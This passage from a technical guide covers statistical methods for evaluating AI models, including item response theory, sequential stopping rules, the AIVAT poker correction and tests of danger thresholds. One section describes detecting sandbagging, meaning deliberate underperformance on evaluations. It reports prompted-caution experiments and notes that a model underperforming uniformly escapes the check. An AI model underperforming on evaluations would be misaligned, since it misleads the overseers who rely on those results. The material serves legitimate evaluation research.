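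Screening long tasks one at a time is therefore expensive. At $50 an hour, paying 40 people to attempt an eight-hour task would cost $16,000. Screening groups of tasks that share a feature, such as reading diagrams or remembering obscure facts, is more realistic. Ten similar tasks with four people on each give as many human trials as one task with 40, but they can only reveal a difference that the whole group shares.

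The evaluator has to match people and models by ability band using tasks that are equally hard for both. The usual approach is to start with all the tasks, drop those that fail the screen, estimate the abilities again and repeat. This finds tasks that differ from the rest, but it can't detect a difference that affects every task. If every task is one unit harder for models, their estimated ability will be one unit too low.

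A failed screen is sometimes a sign that a test measures several abilities. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. Thirteen questions failed the screen when they matched the models on a single overall score, but only one failed when they matched them separately on each of the three types of question. The separate scores may also have hidden some real differences between the two developers' models, so the result doesn't rule out such differences.

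Translating a question can also change its difficulty, which matters when an evaluator recruits people who speak another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of questions in a multilingual mathematics benchmark, and 32% in MMLU, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift across the two benchmarks would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

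An evaluator shouldn't automatically delete the tasks that don't fit the scale. If a job involves remembering thousands of obscure facts, those tasks belong in the test, and removing them would hide a real advantage of the model. A sensible approach is to compare the model with a person twice, with and without the flagged tasks. If the model is stronger both times, the flagged tasks don't affect the conclusion. If the answer changes, the model and the person can't be placed on a single scale, and the evaluator should report the groups of tasks separately.

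### Results that do not reflect best effort

All these methods assume that a test-taker tries equally hard on every task. But a person may get bored, and a model may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging.

Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a set of results is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. The most common one is

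l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

The statistic l_z measures how well a test-taker's results fit a single scale of ability. Let p be the probability of passing a task that the scale predicts for that test-taker. The log-likelihood of the results, L, is the sum of ln p for every task passed and ln(1 − p) for every task failed. Its expected value is the sum of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) over all the tasks, and its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) × (ln(p/(1 − p)))². l_z is L minus its expected value, divided by the square root of its variance. A strongly negative l_z means that the test-taker failed easy tasks and passed hard ones.

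Suppose three AI models each pass five out of ten tasks, of which five are easy and five are hard. The Rasch model gives all three the same ability, so it predicts that each has a 90% chance of passing each easy task and a 10% chance of passing each hard one.

| Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 |
| 2 | 3 | −5.27 |

The result in the second row is not unusual. If the predicted chances are right, about 26% of tests like this would produce at least two surprising results, and about one in 7,000 would produce at least six, as in the third row.

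A model that underperforms only on some topics or in some circumstances tends to produce uneven results like these, but one that underperforms equally everywhere looks like an ordinary model of lower ability and can have a normal l_z.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this with 196 HarmBench questions. The researchers used system prompts to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some questions. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

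| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

Comparing each model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of the runs that changed throughout. Combining the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run. But the comparison requires a trustworthy earlier estimate, which a new model doesn't have.

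Extra caution raised the models' safety scores, so the experiment tested whether the method can detect changed behaviour, and only indirectly whether it can detect hidden ability. The researchers also warn that a model trained to underperform might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

A faulty grader, a memorised answer or an uneven mix of abilities can also produce a low l_z, so the evaluator should read the transcripts of the surprising trials before concluding anything about effort. The model behind an online service can also change during a long evaluation. One service in the study gave different answers from two months earlier on 34% of the questions in TruthfulQA, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation. Repeating a few inexpensive questions on each day of testing would reveal a change that large.

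### Whether the scale has equal steps

Even if one number per test-taker predicts every result, the differences between those numbers may not measure how much more capable one test-taker is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

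Item response theory places test-takers on a scale of log-odds. Lewis argues that this does not avoid the problem, because the spacing on the scale comes from the assumed success curve, and other curves can fit the same data about equally well. On the benchmark scores that Ho and colleagues used for their common scale, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance and a curve made of straight lines explained 86.8%. The Rasch model has a consistent unit, but that unit measures the odds of answering questions correctly, which is not the same as being good at mathematics. Mokken scaling drops the assumption about the curve's shape and can only rank test-takers.

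Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis thinks it leads to strange conclusions. The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 more than doubled the time horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. We can't tell from the data which description is right.

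The mix of skills a scale measures can also change from its low end to its high end. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus more on reasoning than older benchmarks do, and they discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply. Lewis suggests that this might explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Lizka (2026) also warns against looking for speed-ups in scores that have no natural units, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*.

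The objection is strong against claims about how fast capability is growing, or claims that one model is twice as far ahead as another. It matters much less for choosing between two models or deciding whether a model is above a set level, because both need only an order. Exam scores also look like quantities, but schools and employers mostly use them to rank people or decide who passes.

The objection doesn't undermine the methods for choosing tasks either. If an evaluator stretches one part of the scale and shrinks another, moving abilities and difficulties together, every predicted chance of success stays the same. The Fisher information of every task the model could attempt next changes by the same factor, so the same task remains the best choice.

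However, AI systems can't always be ranked. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the theoretical basis for ordering their attributes can be weak. There is no single correct order when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or when two models have opposite strengths. The safest claims therefore name the tasks or the opponent, for example "passes these eight-hour tasks about half the time". Epoch AI calls a value on its capabilities index "an abstract number" on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

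## How many trials to run and when to stop

A match needs enough trials to show which player is stronger, but extra trials use up expert time or agent runs that could have gone to other tasks. The simplest solution is to fix the match length before the first trial, based on the smallest difference that matters and the risk of error the evaluator will accept.

### A fixed match length

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is merely equal to its opponent or would win 65% of games, a lead of about 108 Elo points. The evaluator could wrongly call an equal model stronger, or miss a lead that exists. To keep each risk at 5%, the number of games has to be

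n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.65, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve. The match needs about 115 games, and the evaluator calls the model stronger if it wins at least 67 of them. Accepting a 20% risk of failing to detect the lead would cut the match to about 67 games.

Halving the difference in win rate that a match needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of games required. With 40 games, an evaluator can distinguish a player who wins 75% of the time from one who wins half the time, but can't do the same for a player who wins 65%.

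### Wald's sequential test

A fixed match continues to the end even if one side wins the first 30 games. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, checks the evidence after every game. It keeps a running score that compares how well the two hypotheses predict the results:

- A win adds ln(0.65/0.5) = 0.262.
- A loss adds ln(0.35/0.5) = −0.357.
- The match stops in favour of 65% when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
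- It stops in favour of 50% when the score reaches −2.94.

With different error rates, the upper limit is ln((1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate) and the lower one is ln(miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)). In this example, twelve straight wins or nine straight losses end the match. A more typical match might go like this:

| Games | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 1.53 |
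| 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.68 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 3.07 (stop) |

If the model's true win rate is 65%, the score rises by an average of 0.0457 per game, and the match takes about 58 games on average. If the players are equal, it takes about 56. The true averages are a few games higher because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The next table compares the sequential test with a fixed-length match, assuming 5% error rates for both and no draws.

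| Win rate to separate from 50% | Elo gap | Fixed match | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.7% | 5 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,077 | 529 |
| 60% | 70 | 265 | 132 |
| 65% | 108 | 115 | 58 |
| 75% | 191 | 38 | 20 |

The saving is an average, and some matches run long. Matches take longest on average when the model's win rate is between the two hypotheses, at about 58%. The 65% test then averages around 100 games, and about one match in ten lasts more than 200. An evaluator with a limited budget should set a maximum length in advance and report a match as undecided if it reaches that limit.

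The test is also designed to choose between two hypotheses, not to measure the gap between the two sides. Stopping a match because one side is ahead tends to exaggerate the lead, so the final win rate must be corrected.

### How chess developers use it

The developers of the chess program Stockfish use a sequential test to decide whether a proposed change makes it stronger. Most changes are worth only a few Elo points and take many games to detect, so halving the number of games saves a great deal of computing. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes a generalised version of the test, which estimates unknown quantities such as the draw rate from the games themselves. The developers set the test's limits in "normalized Elo", which accounts for how noisy the games are, so the expected length of a test depends only on those limits, not on the draw rate or the openings.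 They use a separate formula to estimate the Elo gain after a test has stopped.

Suitable limits depend on the size of the expected gain. In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Larry Kaufman described using Stockfish's limits at the time, −1.5 and +4.5 points, to compare two search depths of the program Komodo. Gary Linscott replied that those limits suited small improvements and that a difference of 60 to 70 points needed different ones. If the true gap is 65 points and there are no draws, limits of −1.5 and +4.5 take about 940 games on average, while limits of 0 and 65 take about 155.

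*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies the same test to the probabilities that two language models give to each piece of a text, to calculate how much text it takes to show which model predicts better.

### Why repeated checks inflate errors

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check at the planned end of the match. An evaluator who checks along the way and stops at the first significant result has more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. The table shows the risk of this error when two players are equal, the checks are evenly spaced, and each check uses the usual 5% limit. The last column shows the stricter limit that keeps the overall risk at 5%, using a method Stuart Pocock published in 1977.

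| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm | Limit needed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.8% |

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used Pocock's method to evaluate AI models in batches of 100 questions. The evaluator must choose the number of checks in advance, and more checks raise the maximum length of the test. With five checks and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the maximum is about a fifth longer than a test of fixed length. The method assumes that average scores roughly follow a normal curve, so it suits large question sets better than a match of 40 games.

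Wald's test avoids this inflation because its limits allow for a check after every game. The running score is the logarithm of a ratio. Each win multiplies the ratio by 1.3, and each loss multiplies it by 0.7. When the players are equal, these multipliers average 1, like the payouts of a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching $19, however long she plays. The test's limit of 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, so the score of two equal players also has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching it.

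### Confidence sequences

Wald's test requires two hypotheses. An evaluator with no particular win rate in mind can instead use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each trial. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true win rate, so the evaluator can check the results at any time and stop for any reason, including running out of money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, uses the term "anytime-valid" for methods that allow a check after every result.

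One simple version for wins and losses keeps every win rate p for which

P(exactly s wins in n games, if the win rate is p) ≥ 0.05 / (n + 1)

This uses the same betting argument as Wald's test, but compares p with an equal mixture of all possible win rates instead of a single alternative. The resulting interval is wider. The table assumes the model has won 65% of its games at each point.

| Games | Interval for one planned check | Confidence sequence |
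|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43–82% | 33–90% |
| 100 | 55–74% | 49–79% |
| 400 | 60–70% | 57–73% |

In the earlier example, 28 wins in 40 games were enough to accept a 65% win rate over 50% under Wald's test. The confidence sequence at that point runs from 46% to 88%, so it doesn't exclude an equal match. If wins continue at a steady 65%, it first excludes 50% after about 113 games, almost as many as the fixed match required. Wald's test is therefore better for a yes-or-no question with a known margin, while the confidence sequence is better when the evaluator can't control the match length, for example because experts may leave early.

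### Stopping at a chosen precision

Evaluators can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. Arviv and colleagues tried this on the results of 206 models that interpret images and text. Stopping when the margin of error reached 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. Stopping when further questions barely improved the precision saved 44%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a similar tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool stops repeating individual questions as well as whole tests. In nine experiments of about 2,000 trials each (about 200 questions, ten runs per question), it would have cut 57–97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.6 percentage points. The default target is an interval five points wide, which takes about 1,900 independent trials when the success rate is near 50%. Some of the savings therefore probably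 came from the tool's fallback rule, which stops the trials when the interval is no longer narrowing quickly, even if it is still wide.

If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. This makes it less likely to stop early and miss a rare success.

These savings come from tests that were already long. After 40 trials at a 50% success rate, the margin of error is still about 15 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* also warns that comparing models with similar performance may require almost the full benchmark, whatever the stopping rule.

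### Repeating a task or adding a new one

All these calculations assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. If an evaluator runs n tasks m times each, the results are worth

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

runs on separate tasks. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, repeats add nothing.

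METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the variance between tasks is 1/6 and the total variance is 1/4, so ρ is 2/3. Six runs on one task then give as much information as single runs on 6/(1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 1.4, different tasks. An unlimited number of runs would give only as much as 1.5 tasks.

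METR's results for other models show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would be true of only about 60% of pairs.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation directly by running most agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. On FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents, the range was 0.50 to 0.71. The next table shows how much information 40 runs provide at two levels of correlation.

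| How the 40 runs are divided | Worth in separate tasks if ρ = 0.30 | If ρ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 40 |
| 20 tasks, 2 runs each | 31 | 24 |
| 10 tasks, 4 runs each | 21 | 13 |
| 5 tasks, 8 runs each | 13 | 7 |

New tasks are therefore better than repeats if they cost no more. If they cost more, evaluators can use the same rule as for choosing between more people and more trials per person, with tasks in place of people and (1 − ρ)/ρ as the ratio of the two variances. If adding an eight-hour task means paying one person $400 to attempt it, each run costs $32 and ρ is 2/3, the best number of runs per task is 2.5. Evaluators also need repeats to measure how reliably a model does a particular task.

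Counting repeated runs of the same task as independent trials can push a sequential test's error rate well above the intended level. In Wald's test of a 50% pass rate against 65%, twelve successes in a row end the test in favor of 65%, and six runs on each of two tasks could supply them. A model with an overall pass rate of only 50% might still pass a third of tasks every time. It would then pass all twelve runs on two random tasks at least 11% of the time, which is already more than double the intended error rate.

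### Paired tasks and swapped sides

An evaluator can often reduce the effect of luck without adding trials. The easiest way is to give two models the same tasks, so that neither has an easier set. Suppose each model attempts 30 tasks and passes half. With separate tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 13 percentage points. With the same tasks and a correlation of 2/3 between the models' results, it is 7.5 points. Getting it that low with separate tasks would take about 90 tasks per model. The gain is smaller if the models tend to fail different tasks.

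When chess testers play an opening twice with the sides swapped, the two games need to count as a pair. Suppose two equal programs play an opening in which White wins 80% of the games and Black wins the rest. Each program's total score over the pair has a variance of 0.32, but an evaluator who treats the games as unrelated would calculate 0.50 and run about 56% more games than necessary. The Stockfish project avoids this mistake by sorting pairs into five outcomes, from two losses to two wins, and reports a substantial saving.

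Poker matches can use a similar method, called mirrored deals. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes how the Annual Computer Poker Competition replayed the same deck so that each program played the same cards, which lets the evaluator compare what the programs won from the same position. People would remember the cards, so matches against humans need two people to play each deal. When the program Claudico played four professionals in 2015, each professional had a partner who played the same hands with the cards reversed (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*). Swapping cards removes much of the luck of the deal, but differences in how the two partners play a hand still add noise.

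### The AIVAT correction

Poker researchers have gone further by estimating how lucky each player was and subtracting the luck. The general method, known as control variates, uses a second quantity, w, whose true average the evaluator already knows:

corrected result = result − c × (w − average of w)

The correction averages zero, so it doesn't favour either player. With the best choice of c, it reduces the variance to (1 − r²) times its original value, where r is the correlation between w and the result. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by 64%, so the same precision needs 64% fewer trials. In a software test, w could be the pass rate of earlier models on each chosen task, because the evaluator knows the average pass rate over the whole task bank.

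Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a version for games with hidden information. It works in three steps:

1. After each deal of cards, compare the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtract the difference.
2. Do the same for each random choice by the program, whose probabilities the researchers know. A bluff that happened to come at a good moment then counts as luck.
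3. Average the result over all the hidden cards that the program could have held while making the same moves.

For example, if a player receives two aces and this hand is worth two big blinds more than an average one, AIVAT subtracts two big blinds from the player's winnings. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Bad estimates of a position's value make the correction less effective but not biased. Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar gain, with AIVAT cutting the standard deviation by 68% over a million hands that a program played against itself.

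Researchers have to choose the estimates before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands from a match between the program Pluribus and professionals, and chose the estimates afterwards to minimise the variance. Every player then appeared to have won heavily, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing the estimates differently, they could make the same player appear to have significantly won or significantly lost. The same danger applies to any correction an evaluator chooses after seeing the results.

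### What the poker matches showed

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider a lead of 50 sizeable. The table lists the best-known matches in no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet all their chips.

| Match | Hands | People | Program's result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | 4 | lost by over 90 | about ±90 |
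| DeepStack, 2016, raw | 44,852 | 33 | +492 | ±220 |
| DeepStack, 2016, with AIVAT | 44,852 | 33 | +486 | ±40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | 4 | +147 | about ±80 |
| Pluribus, 2019, against five people | 10,000 | 13 | +48 with AIVAT | ±49 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one person | 10,000 | 2 | +32 with AIVAT | ±29 |

Claudico's loss was large by professional standards, but Burch and colleagues describe it as only on the edge of statistical significance, even after four people had each played for dozens of hours. The longer, 20-day Libratus match gave a clear overall result, but its results were still too noisy to compare the four professionals with one another, according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). A later program played 7,500 hands against one of the four, and the researchers based that player's pay on the luck-corrected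 score to encourage good play.

In *DeepStack* (2017), the AIVAT correction reduced the margin of error by as much as playing 30 times as many hands would have. With results as noisy as that match's, measuring a lead to within 50 per hand would take about 870,000 hands without AIVAT and 29,000 with it. The top-ranked professional won 515 per hand before the correction, but the corrected estimate put DeepStack ahead by 70, with a margin of error of 119. DeepStack significantly beat ten of the eleven players who completed 3,000 hands.

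The evidence for Pluribus is much weaker than the evidence for DeepStack. Kim and Sandholm note that Pluribus lost chips overall against tables of five people, and that the result was positive only after the correction. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test for a win by Pluribus, but a two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. The match in which one person played against copies of Pluribus gives some independent support.

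All these margins of error account for luck in the hands played but not for the choice of players, so they don't show how a program would do against professionals in general.

### Short matches in chess and Go

The most famous matches in chess and Go were thousands of times shorter. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. If the two had been equally strong and each game had a 50% chance of being a draw, Deep Blue would have won a six-game match 39% of the time, so the score was almost no evidence of which player was stronger.

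In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games 19% of the time. The 95% interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game runs from 28% to over 99%, which corresponds to a rating anywhere from about 160 Elo points below Lee's to more than 900 above it.

Both matches did show that a program could beat a top player under normal match conditions, since one win is enough for that, but showing which side was stronger took more games. Around the start of 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss. A player with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. The opponents and time limits differed from those of the Lee match, but these games were far better evidence that the program was much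 stronger than people.

A Go match needs fewer games than a poker match because luck has little effect on the result of a single Go game. When testing AI agents, it similarly helps to remove chance failures, such as broken tools and unreliable graders, before adding more runs.

### Statistics for small samples

Standard formulas can fail badly with few trials. If a model passes ten tasks out of ten, the usual normal formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the observed results at random, gives the same answer because there are no failures to draw. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

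(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Ten passes out of ten give an interval of 72% to 100%, and seven out of ten give 40% to 89%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many such methods in simulations with fewer than 100 items. The resulting advice for pass-or-fail results is:

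- Use the Wilson interval for one model's pass rate.
- Use the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models on the same tasks. It adds one imaginary task that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes.
- Use McNemar's mid-p test for a p-value on the same comparison. It considers only the tasks on which the models differ.
- Avoid bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

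Suppose two models attempt the same 40 tasks. Only the first model passes nine of them, and only the second passes another two. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference in pass rates is 1 to 33 percentage points. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.039, while a more conservative version, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, gives 0.07. The choice of method here determines whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, so the evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

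Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This minimum is sensible for graded scores, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few results. But it is too strict for pass-or-fail tasks, because exact binomial confidence limits are valid for any number of independent trials.

If an AI model grades the work, its errors need a correction too. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, false alarms were often most common when the AI grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. A grader can agree with people on most items and still consistently score one model slightly too high. Having people grade a random sample makes it possible to estimate and remove that bias.

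### A plan for 40 trials

Suppose the old version of an agent passes half of a group of long tasks. The evaluator can do at most 40 runs and wants to know whether the new version is clearly stronger, passing 75% of the same tasks.

1. Run four easy tasks and read the transcripts, to find faults in the tools or the grader. Leave these runs out of the score.
2. Choose 36 different tasks from the group, from as many task families as possible. Put them in random order and plan one run of each.
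3. Pause after 18 runs. If at least 14 have passed, conclude that the new agent is stronger. If nine or fewer have passed, conclude that it has not reached 75%. Stop the comparison in either case.
4. Otherwise, run the remaining 18 tasks, and conclude that the agent is stronger if at least 24 of the 36 have passed.

If the new agent is no better than its predecessor, testers using this plan will wrongly conclude that it is stronger 4% of the time. If its pass rate is really 75%, they will miss the improvement 9% of the time. The comparison takes 25 or 26 runs on average. If ρ is 2/3, dividing the same 36 runs among six tasks would raise the standard error of the pass rate from 8 to about 17 percentage points.

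Stopping early leaves 18 runs for other questions. If the agent has done well, the evaluator can use them on tasks about 190 Elo points harder, where the agent should pass about half the time. With a discrimination of 1 and known difficulties, the standard error of the agent's estimated ability would then be about 62 Elo points.

The plan depends heavily on the predecessor's pass rate. If the tasks are easier than the evaluator believes, and the predecessor would pass 60% of them, the risk of wrongly calling an equal agent stronger rises from 4% to 28%. The evaluator should therefore use the predecessor's recorded results on the same 36 tasks, or rerun it on them if the records are missing or the testing software has changed.

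## Testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

AI developers set danger thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a delayed release. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

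An evaluator who only has to decide whether a model is above or below a danger threshold doesn't need a precise estimate of its ability. If the model is far below the threshold, a few trials are enough to show this, and the best tasks for showing it are different from those that would best measure the model's ability.

### The best tasks for a decision

Suppose the threshold is an ability of 1 and the model's true ability is −1. The evaluator runs Wald's sequential test, weighing an ability of 0.5 (below the threshold) against 1.5 (above it), on tasks with a discrimination of 1. The average evidence per trial that the model is below the threshold is

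evidence = p × ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

Here p is the model's chance of passing the task, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances for test-takers with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5.

| Task difficulty | Model's chance of passing | Chance for a model at the threshold | Fisher information about ability | Evidence for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the model's level) | 50% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
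| 0 (midway) | 27% | 73% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 1 (the threshold) | 12% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The evidence from each trial is almost exactly equal to the gap between the pass rate expected at the model's level and the pass rate expected at the threshold. This gap is widest on tasks whose difficulty is midway between the two levels. With 5% error rates, the test takes an average of about seven tasks if they are midway, eight if they are at the threshold, and nine if they are at the model's level.

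Since the difference is so small, tasks at the threshold are usually the safest choice. The evaluator doesn't know the model's ability in advance, and if it is close to the threshold, tasks near the threshold are best. Their results also depend less on the assumed success curve.

The hard part is choosing tasks at the threshold, meaning tasks that a barely dangerous model would pass half the time. Testers usually have to judge which tasks these are before any such model exists to check their judgement. If the tasks are one unit too hard, the test will tend to clear models up to one unit above the intended limit.

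### Unequal costs of error

When the tasks are at the threshold, the sequential test in the example becomes counting. Each failure adds 0.5 to the evidence that the model is below the threshold, and each pass subtracts 0.5. With 5% error rates, the test stops when the numbers of failures and passes differ by six.

Equal error rates make sense only if the two errors are about equally bad. Releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than delaying a safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how strong the evidence must be before release:

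required factor = (cost of a missed danger / cost of a needless delay) × prior odds of danger

To clear a model, the evaluator needs results that are some factor more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, that factor is 100. If the evaluator starts with only a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the factor is about 11. With tasks at the threshold, reaching a factor of 100 requires ten more failures than successes, and reaching 11 requires five more.

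An evaluator can also set the two error rates directly. If they accept a 1% risk of clearing a dangerous model and a 10% risk of flagging a safe one, they would now clear the model once failures outnumber passes by nine, and flag it once passes outnumber failures by five.

| | Six failures or six passes | Nine failures or five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of clearing a model at 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
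| Risk of flagging a model at 0.5 | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Average tasks for a model at −1 | 8 | 12 |
| Average tasks for a model at 0.5 | 22 | 32 |
| Average tasks for a model at 1 | 36 | 45 |
| Average tasks for a model at 1.5 | 22 | 20 |

The extra caution makes the test slower to clear safe models and slightly quicker to flag dangerous ones. An evaluator who can run only 20 tasks should decide beforehand what to do if the result is still inconclusive. When missing a danger would do great harm, the sensible default is to treat the model as dangerous.

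OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way before it released GPT-6 Astra. It announced that, given strong preliminary results, it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion that requires much less evidence than showing that the model had it. Safeguards can also reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Anthropic was somewhat unsure of its judgement of the biological risk from Claude Fable 5.1, and deployed the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5.

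These calculations require the developer to say what result would count as crossing the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on those models, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that they had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have triggered it. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, for example, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had named a limit in advance, readers could judge how close that score came.

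### What zero successes prove

A model that never succeeds may still have some chance of succeeding. If it fails n independent trials in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on success rate | Distance below the tasks' difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | at least 1.1 units |
| 30 | 9.5% | at least 2.3 units |
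| 100 | 3% | at least 3.5 units |

The last column assumes a discrimination of 1. If the threshold is passing certain tasks half the time, ten straight failures on them are good evidence that the model is below it, but they are poor evidence if even rare successes would be dangerous. An attacker can often try again, and a model with a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

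The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the evaluator counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

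Repeated runs of a task are not independent, so 30 failures across three tasks are weaker evidence than one failure on each of 30 tasks.

A run of failures can also mean that the test is bad at revealing the ability. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, to measure how often the test detects it. But a high detection rate doesn't make a test informative if the test flags safe models almost as often. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5.

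If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one after seeing the last response, the whole sequence counts as one trial because the prompts aren't independent. A second trial requires starting over, ideally with a different expert. Red-teaming reports that count every prompt as a trial can make a few trials look like hundreds.

### Bounding one model or comparing two

Kaur's July 2026 study applied these calculations to eight sets of prompts and questions used in safety testing. It distinguishes between using a test to put an upper limit on how often a single model responds harmfully and using it to show that one model does so less often than another. The second use takes many more prompts.

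The next table assumes that the prompts are independent. The third column gives the power, or the chance of detecting the difference between a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. The last two columns give the chance that a test finds no harmful responses from a model with the stated rate.

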